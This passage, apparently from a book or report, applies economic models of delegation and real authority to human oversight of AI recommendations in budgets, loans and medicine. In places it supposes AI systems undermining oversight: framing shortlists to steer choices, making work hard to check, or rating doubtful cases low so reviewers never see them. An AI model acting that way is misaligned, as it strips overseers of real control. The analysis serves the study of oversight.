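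In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino (2007) reached the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict, provided the veto makes the agent drop poor proposals he would otherwise carry out and such proposals are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to the probabilities of the different states. In the budget example, the veto is better if each state from 0.18 to 0.30 is more than three times as likely as each state from 0.30 to 0.66.

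The model also applies to a doctor who profits from overtreatment and a patient who can only accept or refuse. The doctor misstates the diagnosis to prevent a refusal. The poor information may harm the patient more than the extra treatment does, and a study that counted only treatments would not measure that harm.

If the principal can choose the default, a veto can match the best cap. Mylovanov sets the default at 1 − b, which is 0.88 here. When the state is 0.5, the system proposes 0.62. The official would rather have 0.5, but refusing would give her 0.88, so she approves without having promised to. In the equilibrium Mylovanov describes, she refuses anything above 0.88 and her loss is 0.0121, as with the cap. The veto is also simpler to write down, because she specifies one default instead of every permitted decision. However, the smaller the bias, the more extreme the default has to be.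 With a moderate default, she would be tempted to refuse proposals that she should let through.

An approval prompt gives a person a veto over an AI agent's next step, such as a payment or a command. Refusing usually means nothing happens, so the designer has little choice of default. If a refusal in the budget case meant spending nothing, the loss in the most informative equilibrium would be b² + 2b³/3, or 0.0156, which is still above the loss from full delegation. Mylovanov's solution would release 0.88 whenever the official refused, which few people would accept as a safety control. Marino's condition is easier to meet if many of the agent's proposals are worse than doing nothing.

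The models also assume that the person approving a proposal knows the system well enough to work out which states might have produced it. An overseer of a new AI system may not know it that well. Some approval screens let her edit the proposal or ask for another, so she is no longer limited to two outcomes and the proposal becomes ordinary advice.

### A short list of options

The official who bound herself to sign either 0.31 or 0.69 had what Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, call limited authority. Their example is university tenure. A university could defer a decision or raise a lecturer's pay without granting tenure, but it commits to promoting or dismissing lecturers at the end of a fixed period. The department then makes its recommendation knowing these are the only two outcomes.

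At b = 0.12, ordinary advice leaves the official with a loss of 0.0352. She can credibly keep up to five options, but the best list has four, at roughly 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, and reduces her loss to 0.0156. Full delegation does slightly better at this bias, but Kolotilin and colleagues calculate that limited authority does better when b exceeds about 0.197.

Keeping more options can make the principal worse off. At b = 0.2, the best list has two options, 0.29 and 0.71, and gives her a loss of 0.0392, compared with 0.0400 under full delegation. A list of three has to be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because if the options were any closer together, she would sometimes pick a lower figure than the system recommended. With this list, the system would recommend 0.1 only in the lowest tenth of states, and her loss would rise to 0.0433.

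Kolotilin and colleagues point out that firms already configure management software to make some decisions unavailable. A screen for reviewing AI recommendations could offer four funding levels and no way to enter another figure. But the official gains only if the system's reports change in response to the restricted list. A human adviser might see that exaggerating no longer helps, while a model trained before the list existed might go on reporting as before. The benefit also disappears if an administrator can restore the missing options in hard cases.

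### Supervisors between the two parties

Dessein also identified cases in which the principal does best to let an intermediary decide after hearing the informed agent's advice. The intermediary's aims lie between the principal's and the agent's, so the agent has less reason to mislead the intermediary than to mislead the principal. In an earlier version of the paper, Dessein described the purpose as limiting the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

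An intermediary with bias m chooses his best estimate of the state plus m, which adds m² to the principal's loss. The agent's advice to him is as imprecise as advice to the principal from an agent with bias b − m. At b = 0.25, where direct advice is useless to the principal, an intermediary with a bias of 0.125 can learn which of two intervals contains the state. The principal's loss is then 0.0521, compared with 0.0625 under full delegation. No intermediary helps when b is below 1/6, because the principal would lose more in information than she would gain in control.

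The table compares the official's expected losses. The veto figures are for the most informative equilibrium with a default between b and 1 − 3b.

| Arrangement | b = 0.12 | b = 0.20 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 0.0144 | 0.0400 | 0.0625 |
| Delegation with a cap of 1 − b | 0.0121 | 0.0293 | 0.0417 |
| Veto | 0.0167 | 0.0507 | 0.0833 |
| Best short list | 0.0156 | 0.0392 | 0.0482 |
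| Best intermediary | No gain | 0.0384 | 0.0521 |

The cap gives the smallest loss at every bias, so an official who can enforce one has no reason in this example to use a short list or an intermediary. But she may have to enforce it through someone else. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who gives a range of permitted decisions to a senior official, who then sets the range for an informed junior. The minister's preferred cap reaches the junior unchanged only if the senior's bias lies between hers and the junior's.

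Suppose the junior's bias is 0.12. A senior who is thriftier than the minister, with a bias of −0.05, lowers the cap from 0.88 to 0.78, and the minister's loss rises from 0.0121 to 0.0136. A senior with a bias of 0.2 keeps the cap at 0.88 but adds a floor of 0.28, which raises the minister's loss to 0.0165. If the junior's bias were 0.2 and the senior's 0.12, the minister's loss would be 0.0293. With these numbers, the minister does better when the less biased of these two people has the information and the other supervises.

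The AI counterpart is a supervising model that decides on another model's proposals or sets its limits. The assumption that the supervisor's aims lie between those of the overseer and the supervised model is doubtful. If a company trained both models on similar data, they may share a bias. An intermediary with the same bias b would learn everything the other model knew and then choose the budget that model would have chosen, leaving the official with the full b² loss. A supervising model trained to be very cautious would resemble Liang's thrifty senior and block spending that the official wanted.

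### Splitting linked decisions

A principal with two related decisions can delegate one and keep the other. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, shows that this improves the agent's advice on the decision she keeps when the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. When they are substitutes, it makes the advice worse.

In Alonso's model, the best level of each activity rises with a state that only the agent sees. The agent wants to respond to the state more strongly than the principal does, by a proportion a. Each extra unit of one activity raises the best level of the other by k units. If the principal controls both activities, the agent would like her to believe that the state is higher than it really is, by the same proportion a. If he controls one of them, she expects him to set it high and raises the other in response,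 because the activities are complements. He then needs to exaggerate by only a/(1 + k(1 + a)). With a = 0.25 and k = 0.5, the exaggeration falls from 25 per cent to about 15 per cent.

With these values, the principal's loss equals the variance of the state whether she keeps both decisions or delegates both. Sharing them reduces the loss to 0.84 times that amount. At k = 0.5, sharing is best when a is between about 0.20 and 0.34. Below that range she should delegate both decisions, and above it she should keep both. Sharing is never best with an agent who wants lower levels than she does, because his advice remains too imprecise even after it improves.

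A retailer might let an AI system order stock while a manager sets the advertising budget using the system's sales forecast. If the manager expects the system to order too much, she advertises more to sell the extra stock, and the system has less to gain from inflating its forecast. Alonso assumes the two act at the same time, which may not be true here. A manager who sees the order before setting her budget can infer the forecast from it, so a system that anticipates this has a reason to distort the order as well.

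## How real authority passes to the better informed

A principal who keeps the right to make every decision may still control few of them. If her adviser has studied a proposal and she hasn't, she may do best to approve whatever he suggests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can reverse any decision, yet she has less control as the adviser becomes better informed.

### Who is informed and who decides

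Suppose an official is choosing one flood defence to build from several dozen proposals that at first all look the same to her. The best one for her is worth B. The agent's favourite may be a different one. A few are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than building nothing.

The official learns the value of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. She chooses E by deciding how much time to spend, and the burden of spending it, g(E), rises ever more steeply as E increases. The agent becomes informed with probability e. The agent's favourite project is also hers with probability α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In the simplest version, if the two favourites differ, the agent's neither benefits nor harms her.

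There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, she is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. He recommends his favourite and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing gets built.

When the principal has no information of her own, it is rational for her to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal. She gets B with probability α if she approves and nothing if she refuses. So she approves even though she knows the agent proposes what suits him, and in these cases he has real authority.

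- principal's expected payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

If she becomes informed she gets B, and if she relies on the agent she can expect αeB. She investigates until the difference equals the cost of raising E slightly further, g′(E):

- (1 − αe)B = g′(E)

A better informed or more congruent agent therefore gets less scrutiny.

The budget official could adjust for the bias in a recommendation of 0.7 by signing 0.6. A principal who cannot tell the flood defences apart cannot make this kind of adjustment, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. This removes the loss of information that dominates the cheap-talk models and leaves only the loss of control.

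The case for rubber-stamping is weaker if the agent might recommend a harmful project. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This requires hard information, so if the advice is soft, she must accept the risk or refuse. With α = 0.9 and B = 1, she should still approve as long as the average harm from an unwanted project is below 9, so a good record can justify approving proposals that occasionally do great damage.

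### What happens when the AI improves

Let B = 1 and g = E²/2, and suppose the agent is an AI system whose e is fixed. The official then investigates with probability E = 1 − αe. The table compares a weak system with a strong one and with two that are better than the weak one in only one respect.

| System | E | Decisions the AI settles | Approved projects she would not have chosen | Her payoff |
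|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.53 |
| α = 0.5, e = 0.95 | 0.525 | 45% | 22.6% | 0.61 |
| α = 0.9, e = 0.5 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 2.3% | 0.60 |
| α = 0.9, e = 0.95 | 0.145 | 81% | 8.1% | 0.87 |

The official is much better off with the strong system than with the weak one (0.87 against 0.53). Yet the share of all decisions in which she endorses a project she would not have chosen rises from 6.3 to 8.1 per cent. Only one in ten approvals is now a mismatch, down from one in two, but she approves projects more than six times as often. The two middle rows show that better information causes the increase. Improving e alone raises the share of unwanted projects to 22.6 per cent, while improving α alone cuts it to 2.3 per cent.

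These figures assume that she investigates while the AI is still working. Many reviewers start only when a recommendation arrives, and Aghion and Tirole model this sequential case separately. In that case, she investigates with probability 1 − α, however well informed the AI is. Moving from the weak system to the strong one raises the share of decisions the AI settles from 25 to 86 per cent but lowers the share of unwanted projects from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent. Real authority therefore shifts to the AI under either timing, but whether unwanted endorsements rise depends on when she starts investigating.

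### Overload, haste and shared responsibility

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide, of which overload is the most familiar. If one official supervises five of the weak systems and her disutility depends on her total effort, E falls from 0.75 to 0.15 for each. Each system then settles 42.5 per cent of its decisions, up from 12.5 per cent, and 21 per cent of the outcomes are projects she would not have chosen. An engineer who approves the work of five coding agents at once is overloaded in the same way.

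Some overload in a boss is useful when her subordinates are human. If she is too busy to interfere, their proposals are more likely to survive, which gives them a reason to take the initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organisation always gives its superiors more subordinates than their attention alone would justify. They add that a promise to play golf would not work as well, because the boss could come back early. An AI system with a fixed e does not work harder when its supervisor is busy, so the organisation gives up control and gains only the saving on reviewers.

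Urgency has a similar effect. In the sequential model, the project earns nothing while the official checks it. If she discovers the answer at a rate of 0.1 per hour at first and does not discount future profit, she should approve immediately whenever α/(1 − α) is at least 0.1 times the number of hours the project stays valuable. That limit is 10 hours when α = 0.5 and 90 hours when α = 0.9. Disconnecting a server during an attack will usually stay valuable for much less time than either limit, so the official should approve a security system's recommendation to do so without checking, though disconnecting the wrong server may do harm that this calculation leaves out.

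Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent with an unwelcome project might hold it back until there is little time to examine it. A superior who suspected this would give late proposals more attention. An office that schedules its AI reports for an hour before the meeting creates the same time pressure without intending to limit scrutiny, so the reviewer can't infer anything about a proposal from its lateness.

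A second reviewer can also make matters worse. Suppose two officials share the benefit of a good decision equally, but each must put in the effort for her own investigation. Each has half as much to gain from checking and hopes the other will do it. With the weak system, each becomes informed with probability 0.27, so the chance that at least one does is 47 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a single official. The result depends on how much more effort it takes to raise the probability of becoming informed. If each official could reach a probability of 0.5 with almost no effort but could go no higher, adding the second would raise the chance that at least one is informed from 50 to 75 per cent. A bank that requires two signatures on every AI credit decision should therefore ask whether its reviewers lack motivation or have reached the limit of what one person can find out.

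The superiors of an AI system often have different aims too. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI "layered" because the company that provides the system shapes the interaction. *Behavioural feasible set* distinguishes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, the organisation that buys it writes the prompts and arranges the workflow, and the user asks the questions and judges the answers. If a slant in the recommendations comes from the training, the user and her employer may both be unable to correct it, even if she notices it.

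Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters, so that they keep bringing her ideas. Unlike a boss who rubber-stamps proposals, she may know that she would prefer another project and still let theirs go ahead. A hospital could similarly promise that clinicians will override an AI triage tool only when they see a serious danger. The tool would not respond to the promise, but its maintainers might work harder to improve it. In the approval records, a clinician who deliberately chooses not to override the tool would look the same as one who has not examined the case.

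An agent also gains real authority when his results are easier to measure. When a bonus ties his pay to profit, he works harder and his recommendations fit the principal's aims more closely, so she checks less. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in the high-technology ones, whose results were harder to measure. By the same reasoning, managers would check an AI's sales forecasts, which they can score every week, less closely than its advice on a ten-year investment.

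### Whose effort does authority motivate?

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving an agent the formal right to decide is that it motivates him to learn. An agent who expects to be overruled gains little from studying the options. If the principal cannot overrule him, he gets the option he prefers whenever he is informed, so he studies harder. The principal gives up some control in exchange for better-informed decisions. Aghion and Tirole add that the agent may accept lower pay because delegation lets him make the choices he prefers.

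Neither argument applies much to an AI system. Its developer and the organisation that pays for its computing time determine how much it reads, and it does not read more files because its decision will be final. If e is fixed, the principal never gains by giving up the right to overrule. In the worked illustration, she gets 0.375 from full delegation to the weak system and 0.53 if she keeps the right. With the strong system, she gets 0.856 and 0.866. The right is therefore worth 0.16 with the weak system but only 0.01 with the strong one, so an organisation that had to pay for reviewers and delays might reasonably drop it.

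Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to an employee who works alongside an AI. In their model, the principal is an organisation that can give the final decision to the employee, whose aims differ somewhat from its own, or to the AI, which identifies the organisation's best project with some probability and at no extra cost. If the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she puts in less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel". If the employee decides, she gets the project she prefers whenever she is informed, so she puts in more effort.

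Suppose the organisation gets 1 from its own favourite project and 0.9 from the employee's favourite. The employee gets half as much from the organisation's favourite as from her own. With the simple effort cost used above, she always becomes informed if there is no AI, and the organisation gets 0.9. The table shows what happens when the organisation adds an AI that finds the best project half the time.

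| Who decides | Chance that the employee is informed | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, with no AI | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Employee, with the AI advising | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI, with the employee advising | 0.50 | 0.725 |

The AI makes the organisation worse off in both cases because the employee relies on it as a backstop, though leaving the decision with her limits the damage. The organisation does better with the AI than with the employee working alone only if the AI succeeds at least about nine times in ten. That threshold is for an employee who always finds the answer on her own, which is an extreme case. With a less diligent employee, the AI would be useful at a lower success rate.

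Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, so that people keep making an effort. It may even prefer what they call an antagonistic AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because she will then study the options to avoid accepting what it recommends. These conclusions apply when human effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. If the AI is almost perfect, the organisation should let it decide.

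In this model, the AI shares the organisation's aims and the human does not, which is the opposite of the usual worry about oversight. The effect on effort doesn't depend on that assumption, because a reviewer who expects her findings to change few outcomes has little reason to investigate.

Aghion and Tirole give one more reason to delegate, which is that an agent who holds the decision is more willing to share information. Suppose he knows something that would make the principal's investigation easier. If he has the decision, he gains from telling her, because she can advise him when his search fails. If she has the decision, he keeps quiet whenever his chance of being informed, e, exceeds the chance that her preferred option would also suit him. An agent with e = 0.95 would therefore help her only if their interests were almost identical. An AI system would behave this way only if its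 training had led it to favour outcomes in which its recommendation prevails. In that case, the better informed it was, the stronger its reason would be to make its work hard to check.

### What people do with authority in the laboratory

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game. The experiments had 504 participants in total, mostly students in Zurich. Each principal and agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player paid for a chance to see all the cards. The player without authority could then recommend a card, but the player with authority could not see what it would pay unless she had seen the cards herself.

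Before the search, the principal could irrevocably delegate the decision to the agent. Each player's favourite card paid that player 40 points. Fehr and colleagues varied how much it paid the other player, and calculated what a principal who cared only about her own earnings would do.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Observed delegation |
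|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% |

Even when the parties' interests were close enough that principals would earn more by delegating, most kept the decision. Those who delegated earned 30 per cent more in the third version and 45 per cent more in the fourth. Pessimism about the agents does not explain the reluctance, because even by the principals' own expectations of what agents would do, delegating would have been the better choice in 68 per cent of the cases where they kept control in the third version, and in 92 per cent in the fourth. More practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round game with a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

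Principals who kept the decision but failed to learn the payoffs followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time. Those who learned the payoffs always chose their own favourite. This closely matches the model's account of real authority and suggests that people can be reluctant to give up the right to decide, yet readily follow advice they cannot check.

Fehr and colleagues found that a dislike of being overruled accounts for part of principals' reluctance to delegate. Some principals delegated, learned the payoffs and then saw the agent choose his own favourite. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had not learned the payoffs, even though both had earned the same. Anticipated regret could explain this, since the informed principal knows what she would have picked.

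Players with authority also searched more than the model predicted, and players without it searched less. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the subordinates made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing and was nearly always worthwhile. If human reviewers react in the same way to an AI that decides most cases, Athey and colleagues' calculation understates how much checking an organisation would lose. However, the players in Zurich faced other people, and being overruled by software may feel different.

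### Authority on loan

Baker and colleagues describe how a boss who can always overturn a subordinate's decisions can still lend him authority through a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because their future dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking it.

The budget example shows how such a loan can last. With b = 0.1, an official who lets the system decide loses 0.01 a year. If she corrects one budget after seeing the system's choice, she avoids that year's loss. But if the system responds by inflating its figures from then on, her loss rises to 0.0308 in every later year. So she does better leaving the budget alone, as long as the arrangement has no known final year and she gives next year's loss at least a third of the weight of this year's.

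This reasoning applies only if the system changes its behaviour after being overruled. A model that keeps stating its preferred figure cannot punish the official for overruling it, so she should correct the figure every time. The model keeps its loaned authority only while she lacks the information to correct the figure or doesn't realise she has it.

Taking authority back can also be expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop or reverse the project later at a cost. She steps in only if leaving it alone would cost her more. Suppose an AI agent moves a company's records to a new database, and moving them back would cost £40,000. The company will tolerate any fault that it expects to cost less than £40,000, including faults that would have led it to refuse the move if the agent had asked first.

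### Choosing what the principal sees

When an official caps a budget, she sets the permitted range and the system picks a figure within it. An AI that prepares a shortlist reverses these roles. Suppose the right budget is 0.6, the system is biased upward by 0.1, and it presents three options of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An official who could check all three against the files would pick 0.7, the figure that the system's bias favors. Being able to check the list does not help her unless she also thinks of 0.6.

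In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without authority can reveal any subset of the projects it has learned about. Even with hard information, a principal can verify every document she receives and still not know what the agent left out. *Behavioural feasible set* likewise argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep final approval. Busy managers are especially exposed because the system gives them finished proposals with plausible reasons. It can exert the same influence by sorting incoming cases or summarising long documents, since both determine what reaches the manager.

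The paper also measures how far an organisation can shift an AI's recommendation by changing how it describes its circumstances. It uses 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination within the legal limit but rising, and the choice is to continue and monitor or to halt production and find the source. In each dilemma, a vendor's safety training would favour one option. The test adds pressure towards the other, for example by saying that the company is close to bankruptcy, and draws 50 answers in each condition.

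| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor-aligned option without pressure | Cases where pressure reversed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama versions share the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from Meta's later training. When outsiders would bear the consequences, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11 per cent, so an organisation's choice of vendor partly determines the advice it can get.

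Rigidity is not necessarily a fault, since the owner may want a firm recommendation to stop contaminated production. The test also used short prompts and small models. Because the experimenter supplied both options, the test measures how models choose between them but does not show which options they would omit if they wrote the list themselves.

### Losing the skill to check

A principal who relies on an AI may gradually lose the knowledge she would need to overrule it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, investigating then takes her more effort. If it takes twice the effort in the worked illustration, the strong system's share of decisions rises from 81 to 88 per cent and the weak system's from 12.5 to 31 per cent. She then practises even less, which may make investigating harder still.

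The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors performed without the tool once they had begun using it regularly. It compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

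*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors carried out 795 unassisted examinations before exposure to AI and 648 after it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before exposure and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When other factors were adjusted for statistically, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after exposure.

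The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions differences in patients, seasonal variation and other trends over time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

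Other evidence is limited and mixed. The review found only this one study that measured loss of skill directly. An editorial in an endoscopy journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors can learn from such tools. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports evidence of deskilling among software engineers as well as physicians. It also reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, though their concern may exceed any actual loss.

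Losing a skill may not matter if its only use was to perform an operation that is no longer needed. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, he says, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But a doctor who has to notice what an AI tool missed still needs to recognise an adenoma without its help, which is the ability the Polish study measured.

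## When following a recommendation amounts to delegating

Taking advice and delegating lead to different budgets because an official who hears 0.7 can sign 0.6. Many decisions that people now make on AI advice don't allow that kind of adjustment. A bank grants or refuses a loan, and an engineer merges code or sends it back. In such cases, a principal who keeps the decision can get exactly the same outcomes as if she had delegated it.

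### One recommendation and two options

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) considers a principal who has no information of her own and must accept or reject a project on a biased expert's advice. It proves that listening and delegating give her the same result as long as the advice is informative, meaning that her decision depends on it. One of its examples is a mortgage application that reaches a bank's underwriters through a loan officer whose pay depends on completing the loan.

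Suppose a credit officer uses an AI system to help decide on loans of a fixed size. Half of all applicants would repay. A repaid loan earns the bank 1, a default loses it 1, and a refusal earns nothing. The developer trained the system partly on lending volume, so it behaves as if a good loan were worth 1.5. The bias in this model is the agent's extra gain from accepting a good project, which here is 0.5.

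The system reads each file and extracts a signal s between 0 and 1. Garfagnini and colleagues often use a linear signal, whose density is 2s for good projects and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally likely, every value of s is equally likely, and s is the probability that the applicant will repay.

The bank gains on average from lending when s is above 0.5. The system recommends approval whenever s is above 0.4, because 0.4 × 1.5 equals 0.6 × 1. The officer sees only the recommendation. In the 60 per cent of cases where the system recommends approval, s averages 0.7, so a loan earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the other cases s averages 0.2, and a loan would lose 0.6. She therefore does best to follow the system both ways. If c is the lowest signal that leads to a loan, then:

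- bank's average earnings per application = c(1 − c)

This gives 0.24 at the system's cut-off of 0.4 and 0.25 at the cut-off of 0.5 that the officer would choose if she could see the signal. Without advice she would earn 0, whether she lent to everyone or to nobody. If she let the system issue the loans itself, it would make the same loans and the bank would still earn 0.24. The 0.01 shortfall comes from lending to the tenth of applicants whose chance of repaying is between 0.4 and 0.5.

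Asking for more detail would not help her. If the system reported 0.45 for one of these applicants, she would refuse the loan, so a system whose objective favored approval would report 0.9 instead. Garfagnini and colleagues show that any informative equilibrium with more than two messages has the same payoffs as one in which the expert says only "accept" or "reject".

With a continuous choice such as a budget, the official can discount the advice, so the bias makes it less precise but leaves her decisions right on average. The credit officer can only approve or reject a loan, and because she follows the recommendation, her decisions reflect its bias. Adding an approve button to a budget does not produce the same result, because the system can still inflate the figure.

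The equivalence ends when the recommendation is no longer worth following. Suppose a default costs the bank 3. A system with a bias of 0.5 now recommends approval when s is above 0.67, and following it earns the bank 0.11 per application. At a bias of 2, the cut-off falls to 0.5 and the approved loans only break even. At any higher bias, the officer should ignore the system and refuse everyone. Delegating to a system with a bias of 3 would lose the bank 0.08 per application, a loss the officer avoids by keeping the right to refuse.

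An agent too biased for the principal to trust would gain by committing to a smaller bias. Garfagnini and colleagues find that it would choose the largest bias at which she would still follow its recommendations. In the example, a vendor that wants as much lending as possible would tune its system to behave as if its bias were 2. The officer would then rationally approve every loan the system recommended, and the bank would earn nothing from the advice. A principal's willingness to follow a system is therefore weak evidence that the system serves her.

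### When advice settles a continuous choice

Formal authority can also stop mattering when the decision is a matter of degree. Deimen and Szalay (2015), in *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations*, imagine a car manufacturer that will sell one new model in Europe and the United States. The American division runs the market study and the European division chooses the design. Tastes in the two markets are positively correlated, and neither division expects to want more of anything than the other, but they may still disagree once the results are in.

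Headquarters decides how closely to study each market. It does best by studying European customers relatively more closely, so that the American division must rely on European evidence even to estimate what Americans want. The American division's favourite design is then an unbiased estimate of the European division's favourite. The American division truthfully reports that design, but not the underlying results, and the European division builds it. If the correlation between tastes is 0.8 and losses are squared, each division's expected loss is a fifth of what it would be without a study. The expected loss is the same if the American division chooses the design itself.

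In Deimen and Szalay's 2019 model, the expert chose what to study, and that choice depended on who would make the decision, which made advice better than delegation. Here headquarters chooses what the expert studies, so changing who formally decides has no effect.

In 1958, James March and Herbert Simon described the underlying mechanism, which they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on only the inference. They observed that the people who do this largely hold the real discretion, regardless of who has the formal power to approve the result. An AI system also absorbs uncertainty when it turns several thousand case files into a paragraph and a number.

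Deimen and Szalay add a case from the 1950s. A manufacturing company was hiring consultants to help install a data-processing system, and one firm had already made an offer. The company's controller asked for a competing offer, chose the firm that would make it, and had his staff write down the criteria for comparing the two. The staff recommended the second firm. He accepted and later called it "entirely their decision". Nobody knows why the staff preferred that firm, and they may have wanted to please him. But a person who decides what an adviser will examine can influence the outcome even if she then accepts every answer. An official has that influence if she chose the files and criteria for her AI system, but if the vendor or another department chose them, her only part in the decision is to sign it.

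The result holds only if there is no standing disagreement. A budget system whose target is always 0.1 higher than the official's would still inflate its reports, however headquarters arranged to read them.

### A test of who decides

In both models, the recommendation is the only thing the principal knows about the case that affects her decision. This suggests a test for de facto delegation, in which the principal keeps the right to decide but the outcome is the one the agent would have chosen. She has in effect delegated the decision if, with the recommendation held fixed, no change in what she knows about the merits would alter it.

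An auditor could run the test on the credit officer with two versions of a loan file. Both carry a recommendation to approve, but one also contains a letter showing that the applicant lost his job last week. The officer has delegated the decision if she would approve both, but not if she would refuse the one with the letter, even if she approves every recommended loan in an ordinary month. The auditor has to choose the facts carefully, because an officer may react to a missing signature and nothing else.

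Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar standard for the records that people and AI agents keep. For each consequential choice, the record should state what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test. The officer might write that she approved a loan but would have refused it if the applicant's income had fallen in the past three months. Someone could later look for applicants whose income had fallen and see what she did. An invented condition can fail that check, but an auditor has nothing to test if she records only her approval. Lumbroso's support comes mostly from personal software projects, so it remains uncertain whether reviewers with hundreds of cases a day could keep such records honestly.

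The table applies the test to five reviewers of the lending system, with the cost of a default back at 1. All of them may overrule the system at any time. A tenth of the applications are for loans ten times the usual size. Earnings are averages per unit of lending requested. "Reads every file" means the reviewer learns each applicant's true chance of repaying.

| Reviewer | System's bias | Agrees with the system | Bank's earnings | Would a relevant fact change her decision? |
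|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Cannot check any file | 0.5 | 100% | 0.24 | No |
| Reverses one recommendation in ten at random | 0.5 | 90% | 0.19 | No |
| Reads only the files for large loans | 0.5 | 99% | 0.245 | For large loans only |
| Reads every file | 0.5 | 90% | 0.25 | Yes |

A reviewer who always agrees because the advice is always right may or may not still have control. One loan officer might read each file and find nothing to correct, while another has learned that the system is reliable and no longer opens the files. Their records would be identical until the system changed. If an update raised its bias from 0 to 2, it would start recommending approval for anyone with a signal above 0.25. The first officer would still earn the bank 0.25, but the second would earn it only 0.19.

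The officer who accepts every recommendation because she cannot check them has delegated every loan decision to the system. Her behaviour is reasonable, as rubber-stamping is for the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. She may still control whether the bank uses the system at all, but that power gives her no influence over which applicants get loans while the bank keeps using it.

When the officer reverses a random tenth of the system's recommendations, the system doesn't decide those cases. But she hasn't decided them on the merits either, because nothing about the applicants affects which recommendations she reverses. Her reversals cost the bank about 0.05 per unit. Overrides that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges departed from identical risk scores differently depending on the defendant's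 race. Those decisions responded to something besides the score, so the test has to be whether decisions respond to information about the merits.

An officer who reads only the files for large loans keeps control of those decisions and delegates the rest. This can be a sensible use of her time, because the large loans make up a tenth of the applications but 53 per cent of the money, and checking them recovers 53 per cent of the loss from the bias. The arrangement is less safe if the system itself estimates the risk and decides which cases to send her, because it could keep a doubtful loan from her by rating its risk as low.

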